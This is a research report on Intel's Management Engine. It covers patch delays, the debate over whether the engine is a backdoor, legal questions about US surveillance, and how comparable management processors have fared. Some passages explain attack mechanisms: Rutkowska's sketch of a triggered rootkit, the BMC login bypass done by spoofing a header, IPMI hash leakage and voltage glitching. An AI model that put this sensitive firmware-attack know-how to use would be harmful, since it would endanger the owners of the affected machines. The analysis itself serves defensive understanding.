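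PC makers can also leave a machine vulnerable by forgetting to turn off the engine's manufacturing mode at the end of production. Makers use this mode to set permanent fuses, including those for Boot Guard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel ME's Undocumented Manufacturing Mode Suggests CPU Hacking Risks*, if a PC leaves the factory in this mode, an attacker could set the fuses first. The PC would then accept the attacker's start-up code, which Positive Technologies warned nobody could ever remove.

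Intel still depends on this chain. The flaws it announced in 2026 include one that lets privileged software tamper with data through the engine and one in AMT that lets someone on the network disrupt a PC without logging in.

### How many PCs are out of date

The figures usually cited come from Eclypsium, which reported in 2022 that 72.3% of the devices on one network were vulnerable to flaws described in one Intel advisory, and 61.45% to those in a second advisory. Both advisories dated from 2020 and included flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network to gain more privileges.

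These figures may be correct, but they are weak evidence about PCs in general. Eclypsium described its sample only as "a production network". It did not say how many devices there were, who owned them, or how it decided that a device was vulnerable. The two percentages are consistent with a network of just 83 devices, though it may have been far larger. If Eclypsium went by firmware version, it would also have counted PCs on which AMT was off and the network attacks could not work. The company sells a scanner for such flaws and recommended it in the same article, so it had a reason to publish an alarming number.

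Eclypsium reported on one network, at most about two years after the advisories, but later accounts made the finding sound broader. In 2026 Techzine wrote that Eclypsium had analyzed "production environments" and found most devices still vulnerable years after disclosure.

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how quickly PCs get new engine firmware. The closest comparison comes from phones, where a fix also goes from a chip company to a device maker and then to the owner. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), a study of Android phone chips, found that phone makers took 52 days after a flaw became public to provide updates for half of the affected models. For 43% of flaws, no phone maker published an update. Microsoft and Apple, which write and distribute their own fixes, had a fix ready on the day the flaw became public for more than three quarters of flaws in their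 operating systems. The study attributes the additional 52 days to the supply chain.

Phones differ from PCs, and an announced fix may reach customers without a public notice. But the identified cause also applies to the Management Engine, and PC makers are probably not much faster than phone makers.

Owners then add their own delay. Security Boulevard's *Absolute Security* (2026) reports data from millions of company devices, collected by a firm that has a commercial interest because it sells software for managing them. Critical Windows updates were an average of 127 days late, compared with 56 days in the previous year's report. The data do not cover firmware, but companies that take four months to install an update that Microsoft delivers to them are unlikely to be quicker with one they have to find on a manufacturer's website.

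This evidence suggests that a large minority of business PCs, and perhaps most, run engine firmware with publicly known flaws at any given time. The true share could be well above or below Eclypsium's figures.

### No known mass compromise

Nobody has publicly documented a mass compromise of PCs through the Management Engine or published evidence of a government using a backdoor built into it. There also seems to be no public case of an attacker running code on the engine of a victim's PC. PLATINUM used a documented feature, and the login flaw was in AMT's web server and gave no access to the engine's code.

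This may mean that such attacks are rare, or that people do not notice them.

Attacks on the Management Engine are probably rare in the field. Most methods of running code on the engine require physical access or deep control of the operating system, and an attacker with that much access can already steal or encrypt the owner's files. The engine's firmware also differs between generations, so an attack on one may fail on the next. Chats from the Conti ransomware gang suggest that easier methods still worked well, since the gang could get past as many as eight well-known security products, although at least three of those gave it trouble. Rapid7 wrote in November 2017 that malicious use of the flaws disclosed that month was "only a matter of time", but nine years later there is still no well-known case.

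Few people would notice such an attack. According to Eclypsium, ordinary security software cannot inspect the engine's firmware, and compromised firmware can return false information to software that queries it. Intel told network administrators that they could detect attempts to exploit the login flaw by inspecting AMT's traffic, but only if that traffic was unencrypted. They also had to distinguish attacks from their colleagues' legitimate use of AMT.

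Attackers have stayed hidden for years in places that are easier to inspect. PLATINUM used one set of tools for at least seven years before Microsoft described it in 2016, and Axios' *Notorious Platinum hacker group resurfaces* (2019) reports that Kaspersky later found another set that had lasted as long. Moore also describes iLOBleed, malware that infected the remote-management computer in some HPE servers. When administrators tried to update the firmware, the malware falsely reported success and remained in place.

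CISA's entry for the login flaw is perhaps the best evidence that the public record is incomplete. CISA considers the flaw exploited but has published no details of a victim or an attack.

Two researchers interviewed by Techzine disagree about how much a company can see from outside the PC. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architecture, argues that the engine shares the PC's network address, so a firewall cannot distinguish a compromised engine's encrypted connection from ordinary web browsing. Aurélien Francillon, who studies firmware backdoors at the French research institute EURECOM, thinks that network isolation and monitoring keep the engine out of reach of nearly all attackers. Goodacre is right about a firewall that allows any web connection. A server allowed to communicate only with a short list of known addresses is much better protected, and such lists are more practical in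 a data center than on an office laptop.

The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. If a gang had used the engine to infect or destroy thousands of PCs, somebody would probably have traced the damage back to the engine, so such a campaign has probably not happened. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against spying on a few chosen targets, because a careful spy would leave little damage to investigate. It is weaker still against a government backdoor, which the government would have strong reasons to use rarely and keep secret.

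## The backdoor charge and Intel's answer

Critics were calling the Management Engine a backdoor before outsiders could read most of its firmware. A backdoor is access that somebody deliberately built in and hid from the owner. People who use the word about the engine may be making any of three claims:

- Intel has already built hidden access into the engine, for itself or for a government.
- Intel, or anyone else with its signing key, could add hidden access later.
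- The engine is a hazard whatever Intel intends, because it is powerful and owners can neither inspect nor remove it.

These claims need different evidence. The AMT login flaw, for example, is strong evidence that the engine is a hazard but weak evidence that Intel meant to let anyone in. If researchers read every line of the current firmware and found nothing suspicious, that would be evidence against existing hidden access, but it would not show what firmware Intel might sign next year.

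### The EFF's post of May 2017

People often cite the EFF for the claim that the engine is a backdoor. They usually mean *Intel's Management Engine is a security hazard, and users need a way to disable it*, a post that Erica Portnoy and Peter Eckersley wrote roughly a week after Intel announced the AMT login flaw. Portnoy and Eckersley argue only that the engine is a hazard, and they never use the word "backdoor" in the post.

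Portnoy and Eckersley assume that all software has flaws, however hard Intel looks for them. Flaws in the engine are in a highly privileged component that the operating system cannot inspect and that keeps no reliable logs. Owners can turn off AMT, but it is only one of several modules, and a flaw in another could be as bad or worse. Because the engine runs only code that Intel has signed, owners cannot remove or replace modules they distrust. Portnoy and Eckersley single out the copy-protection module, which they say works against the user's interests and should never be present by default. They call leaving customers without an opt-out "an act of extreme irresponsibility" and doubt that Intel's processors are suitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure.

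This argument would hold even if everyone at Intel were honest. It also led to a prediction that came true within months, when Intel announced the flaw in BUP, which gave an attacker more power than the AMT flaw had.

On May 12, the EFF corrected two errors in its post that Intel had written to it about. One concerned the local attack on AMT. The other was the claim that the engine is on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, when it is elsewhere in the chipset. The EFF said the corrections did not affect its conclusions, which seems right, since its argument depends on what the engine can reach and who controls its code.

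### What became of the EFF's four demands

Portnoy and Eckersley ended with four demands. By 2026 Intel had partly met one of them.

| Demand | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear documentation of the preinstalled modules and the commands for listing them | Partly met: Intel's engineers have described the engine's design in some detail |
| A way for customers to audit the code | Not met: Intel does not give customers the source code |
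| A supported way to disable the engine | Not met: the HAP bit halts most of it, but Intel does not support that setting |
| A minimal firmware image that the community can audit, or a supported way to choose the modules | Not met: owners made their own reduced images, but only for version 11 and earlier |

The documentation has improved the most. Intel's 2019 Black Hat talk and its engineers' 2022 paper explain how the engine starts, derives its keys and separates its modules. Critics had little of this information in 2017. The EFF asked for a full list of the modules on each model and the commands they accept, but Intel does not seem to have published one.

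Portnoy and Eckersley overstated the problem when they wrote that auditing was impossible because the code was secret. Positive Technologies was reading the main start-up code that same summer. Intel pays for outside audits and code reviews, which may well find flaws, but customers have to trust Intel's account of the results.

The HAP bit, which became public three months after the post, does much of what the EFF wanted from a minimal image. However, the code that still runs is closed source, and Intel can remove the setting at any time.

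Some large customers wanted the same thing. According to Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer*, Google was working in 2017 to remove the engine from its servers. If even Google had to work around the engine itself, an individual owner had little chance of persuading Intel.

### Zammit, Libreboot and the word "backdoor"

Damien Zammit, a developer who wanted to replace the engine's firmware with free software, brought the subject to a wide audience in June 2016 with an article for Boing Boing. Darknet reproduces its opening, in which Zammit wrote that nobody was allowed to audit the engine. Zammit predicted that once someone compromised it, every affected PC would be open to "nearly unkillable, undetectable rootkit attacks".

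This is also an argument about a hazard, but some journalists reported it as the discovery of a backdoor. TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor* cited Zammit for the claim that Intel's chips contain a "secret backdoor". Its columnist doubted that Intel had meant any harm, but still called the engine a backdoor, under a definition that covers any method of bypassing a product's normal authentication. AMT does not fit that definition very well, because it has its own password and Intel publishes manuals for it.

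According to Slashdot's *Is the 'Secret' Chip In Intel CPUs Really That Dangerous?*, another journalist, Andy Patrizio, thought Zammit was frightening people with a "giant what-if scenario" that even Zammit admitted could not happen in our lifetimes. Patrizio presumably meant the time needed to guess Intel's signing key. Zammit agreed that nobody could guess it, but attackers turned out not to need it. An Intel spokesperson told Patrizio that the engine was "very secure". Over the next year and a half, Intel announced the AMT login flaw and then the eight flaws of November 2017. Researchers have shown that Zammit was right about what an attacker could do, although nobody has documented the mass attacks that his article seemed to foresee.

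Libreboot is a project that distributes a free replacement for the BIOS. An older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the engine "a remote backdoor that provides Intel remote access" to any computer that contains it, and says that Intel has publicly admitted this.

No published research supports this charge. The supposed admission is probably Intel's documentation of AMT, but AMT gives access to whoever sets its password, and most PCs do not have AMT. Nobody who has read the firmware has reported a login reserved for Intel. The faulty password check did let people log in without the password on machines with AMT set up, and no outsider can prove that it was an accident. But it would have been a strange backdoor to plant on purpose. A government would probably want one that only it could use, and anyone who noticed this flaw could use it, including against American companies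 and agencies.

Libreboot once advised people with Intel hardware made after 2008 to get rid of it as soon as possible, but it now supports some machines with version 11 of the engine. To install its firmware on them, owners first have to get past Boot Guard, apparently by using the flaws from November 2017, which could also let a spy plant firmware in a PC. Intel describes exploiting them as an attacker running malicious code. Libreboot replies that when Intel talks about security it means "their security, not yours".

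Developers who knew the firmware well also disagreed about whether to call the engine a backdoor. On the coreboot mailing list, Mike Banon (2018) called it "undoubtedly" one, and Nico Huber objected that Banon was claiming to speak for everyone. Banon argued that there is no technical difference between a backdoor and a "frontdoor", a term he attributed to US agencies that want access to sound respectable. An intruder who gets in can do the same things through either, and the PLATINUM group did use a documented feature. But disclosure still matters to the owner, who can leave a known feature off, filter its ports or buy a PC without it.

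### How somebody could add hidden access

Rutkowska made the most careful case that the engine could become a backdoor. In 2015 she called it an ideal place for a rootkit aimed at chosen people, without claiming that one existed. She described how it might work:

1. The operator wakes the rootkit with a secret signal. This could be a special wireless packet sent from near the target, a USB stick, or a string of bytes that reaches the PC's memory when the target visits a certain website.
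2. The rootkit searches the PC's memory for patterns that look like encryption keys.
3. It hides what it finds on the disk, in the flash chip or in the engine's private memory, where the operator can collect it later.

Boot Guard could have a hidden exception too. Rutkowska pointed out that Intel would need to add only one condition to the code that checks the BIOS, telling it to skip the check if a secret value appears at a certain position. Intel could put this in a signed module instead of in the silicon. It could also give the signing key to an intelligence agency, which could write the altered module itself and install it only on its target's laptop, leaving everyone else's firmware clean.

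The engine would also make a backdoor easier to deny. If a company hid one in the main processor and an analyst captured the signal that triggers it, the analyst could send the signal again and prove that the backdoor existed. To prevent this, the processor would have to record which signals it had already accepted. Most processors have no permanent memory for that, but the engine can write to the flash chip and could keep the record there.

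Researchers have since done some things Rutkowska thought impossible, such as reading the boot ROM of one generation of the engine. That makes it riskier to hide a backdoor in code that every PC shares, but it does not help much against a module made for a single target. If an owner suspected such a module, they could read the flash chip with an external device and compare its contents with the manufacturer's firmware, but very few people would think to do so.

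The claim that Intel *could* add a backdoor is well supported, because it follows from the signing system that Intel itself describes. Anyone who wanted to exploit that system would need Intel's help or its key. Microsoft could misuse its Windows updates in a similar way, but many more people examine Windows, and security software can observe at least some of what Windows does.

### Intel's denial

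Steve Grobman, whom TechRepublic identifies as Intel's chief technology officer, answered the charge on the company's security blog in 2016. He wrote that "Intel does not put back doors in its products" and that its products do not give Intel access to a computer without the user's explicit permission. He also wrote that each component has only the privileges it needs, and that Intel can send out firmware updates if a problem arises.

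Intel's denial is clear, and nobody has shown it to be false. Intel also had a strong commercial reason not to plant a backdoor, because it would have lost foreign customers if researchers had found one. But Intel would have issued the same denial if it were lying, and a company under a secret government order might not be free to tell the truth. The denial is therefore only modest evidence. Outsiders studied the firmware for years without finding a backdoor, which is probably better evidence.

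Grobman did not really answer the other two claims. A promise about present products does not limit what Intel could sign later. Updates do reduce the hazard, and Intel has kept its promise to provide them for supported machines. Intel's *2025.1 IPU* (2025), for instance, announces fixes for flaws in the engine and AMT that could give an attacker more privileges. But updates don't help an owner who wants to get rid of the engine.

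### Why Intel keeps control

Intel's security reason for controlling the firmware is that the signature check stops malware from replacing it. If owners could install any firmware, an attacker who had taken over Windows might be able to do the same by posing as the owner. Requiring the owner to press a switch inside the case, for example, could reduce this risk, but many people would still install something harmful by mistake.

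*Why Intel will never let owners control the ME*, an essay updated in 2018, argues that Intel has a commercial reason to refuse, because the engine's copy protection would be worthless to film companies if owners controlled the code. It suggests that Intel's contracts probably forbid such control. AMD, Intel's main competitor, then had to offer something similar or sell processors that could not play the same discs.

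Intel might have to redesign the engine's internals to sell a version without copy protection that owners could control. The essay cites an AMD employee's forum explanation that contracts restricted what AMD could reveal about its graphics chips, because someone who understood an unprotected model could use that knowledge against the protected ones. An open version would therefore need a different internal design solely for secrecy, which would be expensive. The employee was talking about AMD's chips, so extending the argument to Intel's engine is a guess, though a plausible one.

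These reasons explain why Intel will not let owners run their own code on the engine, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse an off switch. A halted engine releases no film keys and leaves malware less code to attack. The HAP bit shows that such a switch was technically possible. Intel may not have wanted to pay for testing and supporting a setting that few customers would use.

### The Chinese accusation of 2024

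The charge that Intel deliberately built in hidden access returned in October 2024, when the Cybersecurity Association of China, a politically influential industry body, called for a review of Intel's products in a WeChat article. TrendForce's *China Cyberspace Security Association Urges Probe into Intel's Security Flaws* (2024) lists the association's four complaints: frequent security flaws, unreliable processors, remote management as a cover for surveillance, and secret backdoors. Law's *Chinese trade body accuses Intel of intentionally backdooring its products* (2024) reports the association's allegation that Intel had put a backdoor for the NSA in "almost all" of its processors since 2008. The article named the Management Engine among the risks, according to Pandaily's *Intel Responds to Accusations of "Cybersecurity Threat" Warned by Chinese Authorities*.

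The complaints about security flaws and unstable processors are better supported than the backdoor charge. Intel had disclosed hundreds of security flaws, and some of its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors were unstable. Those facts do not show that Intel had planted a backdoor, and press reports of the article describe no new technical evidence of one.

The association also had reasons to make the accusation whether or not it was true. Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) describes cybersecurity reviews as a means of political pressure that China's internet regulator had already used against the ride-hailing company Didi and the American memory maker Micron. In May 2023 the regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from using Micron's products. Silicon UK's *Intel Denies Chinese Claims Of Security Issues*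 reports that many saw the ban as retaliation for American export controls. Chinese authorities later raised the possibility of backdoors in Nvidia's AI chips.

Intel had a lot to lose, since the association put China's share of its revenue at nearly a quarter. Intel replied the next day that it had operated in China for almost 40 years and strictly obeyed the law wherever it did business, according to DoNews' *Accused of having product network security risks, Intel Corporation responds* (2024). It added that it had always prioritized security and quality.

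Intel's promise to obey the law is not entirely reassuring to a foreign customer, who worries that American law might require Intel, an American company, to help the NSA.

### The argument in Europe

European governments and companies are spending billions to become less dependent on American technology, and some of them now have the same worry. France's SecNumCloud, a security certificate for cloud services, has almost 1,200 requirements, intended partly to keep customers' data out of reach of foreign courts and agencies. A joint venture of the French company Thales and Google Cloud obtained the certificate in December 2025. Techzine pointed out in 2026 that it covers the service's design, encryption, access rules and ownership, but not the processors the service runs on.

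John Goodacre, who used to direct a British government program on secure hardware, thinks this leaves a large gap because the US could order Intel to use the engine against its customers. Goodacre says that through the engine, "any machine anywhere in the world can hand over its information". Goodacre wrote a 37-page analysis for security managers on the risks of business PCs with Intel's vPro brand. Almost none of the people Goodacre asked at a British government security conference in April 2026 had heard of the engine.

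Aurélien Francillon agrees that SecNumCloud does not directly require providers to prevent firmware backdoors. But he compares such a backdoor to one in a room inside a castle, which an attacker can reach only by first getting past the walls. SecNumCloud requires providers to analyze their risks, control outside access, and divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move around freely.

The two researchers agree that the engine could be dangerous and that AMD's processors have the same problem. But Goodacre expects a determined government to get past the defenses of even a well-run network.

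For the cloud services that SecNumCloud certifies, Francillon has the stronger argument. Stolen data has to leave a data center by some route, even if the thief has Intel's full cooperation. Goodacre's concerns about vPro machines also do not apply directly, because Intel does not support AMT on servers.

Vincent Strubel heads ANSSI, the French agency responsible for the SecNumCloud certificate. He says the certificate was never meant to provide immunity at the chip level. In January 2026 he called it "a cybersecurity tool, not an industrial policy tool" and said that every cloud provider depends on parts that Europe does not fully control. He added that it would be "pure fantasy" to think that only providers using American cloud software have this problem.

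Europe cannot quickly switch to processors of its own. Some Europeans place their hopes in RISC-V, an open processor design, but Francillon thinks it will take decades to compete in data centers. Goodacre worked on the first server processors based on designs from the British company Arm, and says they took almost twenty years to become established.

### Whether American law covers chip makers

This argument centers on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which changed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Techzine writes that hardware makers such as Intel and AMD now "explicitly" fall under the law.

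Section 702 allows the government to demand help from an "electronic communication service provider", a term whose statutory definition does not name chip makers. According to Civic Source's *50 U.S.C. § 1881*, the term covers telephone companies, providers of electronic communication and remote computing services, and other communication services with access to people's messages. RISAA widened it to include other service providers with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications. PolicyRisk's *§1881 Definitions* summarizes the wider definition, which has some exclusions but does not mention chip makers either.

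A government lawyer could still try to fit Intel into the wider definition. The lawyer would have to show that Intel is a service provider, perhaps because it supplies updates and confirms the identity of its chips, and that it has "access" to PCs that now belong to other people. The ability to sign firmware for a PC is not access in the ordinary sense, so this reading seems strained, though not absurd given how broad the wording is. The court that would decide the question usually meets in secret, so the public might never learn the answer.

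Section 702 lets the government collect communications. Even if the law covers Intel, no court seems to have ruled publicly on whether the government could use it to make a company write and sign malicious firmware. The government would then need to get that firmware onto the target's PC. Intel normally sends updates through PC makers, so it could not simply issue an order to any machine in the world.

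Techzine's account of the law's status is also out of date. RISAA extended Section 702 only until April 20, 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Congress put off the deadline twice while it argued about reforms, the second time until June 12, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported. It did not reach agreement in time, and the section was automatically repealed that day, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

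The surveillance has continued anyway. The court approves it for a year at a time and last did so on March 17, 2026. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on the law, explains that this approval and the orders to companies under it remain valid until March 2027. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that companies must still hand over data in the meantime. If Intel had received such an order, it would presumably still have to comply.

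As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled whether to restore Section 702. The government wants it restored, and some members hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden and others oppose a quick renewal without major reforms, Sledge reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). They mainly want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, a change that would not protect a European company.

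## How other management processors have fared

The Management Engine's record could reflect how hard it is to secure any privileged processor, or only how Intel built this one. Seven other designs help distinguish these explanations: AMD's Platform Security Processor, the management controllers in servers, Apple's security chips, Google's Titan, OpenTitan, Caliptra and Amazon's Nitro. This section includes the last four because they may have done better. The group is small and hand-picked, so it can suggest what causes trouble but can't show how often these processors fail.

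### AMD's Platform Security Processor

Since about 2013, AMD has built a second processor into its chips, an Arm core called the Platform Security Processor (PSP) and now renamed the Secure Processor. It starts before the main processor, checks the signatures on other firmware and provides a built-in TPM. On server chips, it also manages the keys used to encrypt customers' virtual machines. AMD signs the PSP's firmware and keeps most of it secret, though in 2023 it published the source code for the part that handles encrypted virtual machines.

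AMD's PCs have usually handled remote management on the network card, so the PSP has avoided flaws like the one in AMT's login. Otherwise, its record resembles Intel's. In January 2018, Cfir Cohen of Google disclosed that the PSP's TPM copied data from a certificate into a buffer without checking that it would fit, the same kind of mistake as in Intel's BUP module. Cohen found it by reading the compiled code.

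The next flaws were harder to repair. In 2019, Robert Buhren and colleagues in Berlin found an error in how the PSP checked signatures on AMD's first generation of Epyc server processors. They loaded their own firmware and extracted the keys that a server uses to prove it is encrypting customers' data. AMD could correct the firmware, but an attacker could reinstall the old version.

Two years later, Buhren and colleagues got the boot ROM to accept their own signing key by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment during start-up. The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc then on sale, and no firmware update can prevent it, but it requires physical access to the server. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a proposal for governance coprocessors, describes this kind of voltage attack as the most common physical attack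 on signed firmware.

Owners can't turn off AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP). Some BIOSes have a setting that limits its contact with the main processor, but the PSP still has to start the machine.

### The management controllers in servers

Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board with its own memory, operating system and network access. It does for servers roughly what AMT does for business PCs. According to Moore, it starts as soon as the server has power, before any of the server's own firmware runs, and keeps running until the power is cut. The BMC's record is especially relevant to AI chips because Petrie and Aarne suggest that a redesigned BMC could serve as a governance coprocessor.

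The American company AMI sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC to more than a dozen server makers. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that could let an intruder take control of MegaRAC without a password.

MegaRAC's web interface, Redfish, normally requires a login, but it can exempt software running on the server itself, which reaches the BMC over an internal link. MegaRAC identified such software by comparing an address in the request's headers with the internal address in its database.

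The BMC's web server always wrote that header itself, so the address should have been reliable, but if a visitor had already sent a header with the same name, the web server kept the visitor's text and added its own after it. MegaRAC read only the first part, which the visitor had written. A stranger could therefore pass as the server's own software and create an administrator account.

The mistake closely resembles the AMT login flaw. In both cases the program let the attacker supply a value that the check depended on, and neither attack broke any cryptography.

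An intruder with this access could install ransomware, replace the firmware, restart the server endlessly or raise its voltages until parts failed. Eclypsium rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity when the interface is open to the internet, and a Shodan search found roughly 1,000 exposed interfaces. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight Nvidia GPUs. AMI had already fixed a very similar flaw in 2023. Eclypsium could not tell whether that fix had been incomplete or a later change had caused the new flaw.

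Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published. On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog, citing evidence of active exploitation, but gave no details of the attackers or victims. Federal agencies had until July 16 to act, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes this as the first BMC vulnerability in the catalog. AMI's patch fixes the flaw, but each server maker has to adapt the patch, and operators then have to take their servers offline to install it.

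One older BMC problem has no such fix because it is part of IPMI, a management standard that many BMCs use. IPMI requires a BMC to send a hash made with an account's password to anyone who asks, before they log in. An attacker can then test guesses on another computer, where failed attempts don't lock the account. Dan Farmer, a security researcher, published this in 2013. In 2026, Moore found 24,129 devices on the internet that still did it, and *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports a separate count of more than 36,000. The remedy is to turn IPMI off where the server allows it.

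### BMCs in AI servers

Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, has repeatedly failed to fix the check that keeps unauthorized firmware off its BMCs. Ivanov (2026), of the firmware security company Binarly, recounts the sequence. Supermicro disclosed the first flaw in January 2025. Binarly bypassed the fix, which led to two more disclosures that September, then bypassed those fixes too. Supermicro disclosed a third round of flaws in January 2026.

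On one device, Binarly ran an altered Linux kernel on the BMC despite a root-of-trust feature meant to prevent that. The BMC also accepted a rollback to older firmware, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026). Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports Binarly's earlier warning that the September flaws could give attackers very persistent access to servers, including those in AI data centers.

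Nvidia's own AI systems have a second management controller, in addition to the BMC, for the board that holds the GPUs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let someone with administrator access to the BMC gain the same access to this second controller. An intruder who had taken over the BMC could use the flaw to get closer to the AI chips.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Moore presented 123 confirmed flaws in remote-management products from 31 vendors. Moore's team used AI models to search 282 firmware versions, then tested promising leads in emulators and on real servers. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but the team found four ways to get in without one. Before this work, an intruder who didn't know a password could easily have taken over 2.0% of the devices the team found on the internet. Counting the new flaws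 raised that share to 22.9%, and raised the share in a sample from inside company networks from 8.3% to 29.2%.

Some of these flaws are in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to firmware like MegaRAC. Moore lists Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro among the companies that use it. Moore's company, runZero, announced a critical login bypass in OpenBMC in September 2026. Google's researchers found an earlier one in 2021, also with a severity score of 10. Another flaw let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators, according to IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868*. The affected products in runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* include both open and closed firmware, so publishing the code has not been enough to keep BMCs safe.

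### Apple's security chips

Apple has included a separate processor called the Secure Enclave in iPhones since 2013. It guards encryption keys and handles fingerprint and face recognition. From 2017 to 2020, Apple also built many Intel-based Macs with a T2 chip, which contained a Secure Enclave and checked the Mac's start-up software. Apple keeps most of the firmware secret and sends updates directly to its customers.

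In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's main chips. It affected every generation from the A5 (2011) to the A11 (2017), and the T2. Apple had corrected the flaw it exploited in newer chips but could not repair the ones it had sold.

The checkm8 attack requires a cable connection to the device, and its effects disappear after a restart. It also does not reveal the owner's passcode, because the Secure Enclave runs separately from the processor it takes over. But in 2020 the Chinese research group Pangu announced a flaw in the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM on some of the same chips, and no update could repair that flaw either.

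Owners can't switch off the Secure Enclave. On a Mac with a T2, they can relax the start-up checks and install another operating system.

### Designs that may have done better

In 2017, Google announced Titan, a chip that checks the start-up firmware of its servers. It does much less than the Management Engine, and no serious flaw in it seems to have become public. Google put a related chip, Titan M, in its Pixel phones from 2018. In 2022, researchers at the French company Quarkslab showed that Titan M could write a single byte outside the memory it was supposed to use. This let them run their own code on the chip and steal keys it was protecting. Google fixed the flaw with an update.

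Google started OpenTitan, an open design for a chip of this kind, in 2019 with the British non-profit lowRISC and other partners. Outsiders can inspect the circuit design as well as the firmware. The design also lets control pass to a new owner, who can then decide which software the chip accepts. The first production chips came out in 2025.

Caliptra is an open design for a block inside a larger chip, such as a server processor or GPU. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. It records which firmware the chip starts and gives the chip an identity it can prove to others. Caliptra's own firmware is mostly written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed an early version in 2023 and published its report.

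Amazon introduced Nitro in 2017. It moves networking, storage and management from a cloud server's main processor to cards that Amazon designs, and a security chip protects the server's firmware. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to these servers or read customers' memory. NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine these claims. A design review is less likely to find coding errors than design flaws.

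| Processor | Main job | Code | Worst known flaw | Can an update fix it? | Can the owner turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Management Engine | Start-up, security, remote management | Secret | Attackers can run code in BUP | Only if the chip blocks rollback | Mostly, with an unsupported setting |
| AMD PSP | Start-up, security | Mostly secret | A voltage attack defeats the boot ROM's signature check | No | No |
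| BMC with MegaRAC | Server management | Secret | Login bypass that attackers have used | Yes | Only by cutting the power |
| BMC with OpenBMC | Server management | Open | Login bypasses in 2021 and 2026 | Yes | Only by cutting the power |
| Apple's security chips | Keys, start-up checks | Mostly secret | Errors in boot ROMs | No | No |
| Google Titan M | Keys and start-up checks in phones | Secret | One-byte error that exposed keys | Yes | No |
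| Google Titan in servers | Start-up checks | Secret | None public | – | Google owns the servers |
| OpenTitan | Keys, start-up checks | Open | None comparable | – | Depends on the device |
| Caliptra | Chip identity, start-up checks | Open | None comparable | – | Depends on the chip |
| Amazon Nitro | Isolation and management of cloud servers | Secret | None public | – | Customers cannot |

### Which features go with trouble

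Intel's record does not look unusual. AMD and Apple also shipped boot ROMs with errors they could not repair, and BMCs have had worse login flaws than AMT. The designs with the cleanest records differ from the others in several ways, so it is hard to tell from such a small sample which differences matter.

AMT, MegaRAC and OpenBMC all accept logins over a network, and all three have let people in without a password. The PSP, Apple's chips and Titan M do not offer network logins, and the serious attacks on them required physical access or prior control of the device. This suggests that much of the danger from strangers on the network comes from remote management, which a governance coprocessor might not need.

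Keeping a program small gives only limited protection. A smaller program has fewer places for errors, but boot ROMs are among the smallest programs covered here and contain some of the most lasting flaws, because nobody can update them. One misplaced byte was enough to compromise Titan M, which was also a small system.

The evidence for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code has some property, is promising but narrow. Amazon's engineers reported in 2018 that they had proved the first code to run on its servers free of memory errors. Such a proof would have ruled out the overflows in BUP and AMD's TPM, as well as the one-byte error in Titan M. But it would not have caught the AMT login flaw, because comparing zero characters is safe for memory, or the MegaRAC flaw, where the program correctly read an address it should not have trusted. Ruling out the AMT flaw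 would have required stating precisely, and then proving, that nobody could log in without a password. A proof about the code also can't stop an attacker from disturbing the chip's voltage.

Outside review does not distinguish the processors with good security records from those with bad ones, since Intel also pays for audits and rewards people who report flaws. The effect of open code on security is hard to judge because OpenBMC is a large system with network services, while OpenTitan and Caliptra are much smaller. Secrecy does not seem to have protected the closed systems. NVIDIA reports that its security researchers found 18 flaws in widely used BMC firmware without access to the source code, and built working attacks for some of them. Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever* reports that the company found the 2023 MegaRAC flaws by studying material leaked after a ransomware attack on a supplier.

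The clean records of OpenTitan and Caliptra are probably due in large part to their short time in use. The AMT login flaw went unreported for seven years and the checkm8 error for about eight, while OpenTitan chips have been in production for less than two years. Caliptra is also too new for its record to mean much.

Titan and Nitro have been in servers for about nine years, long enough for serious flaws to emerge if people are looking. But Google and Amazon keep these chips in their own data centers, where outsiders can't take them apart or copy their firmware. Anyone could buy a Pixel phone with a Titan M chip, and researchers found a serious flaw in that chip within four years. The server version of Titan may be safer, but fewer people have had the chance to attack it.

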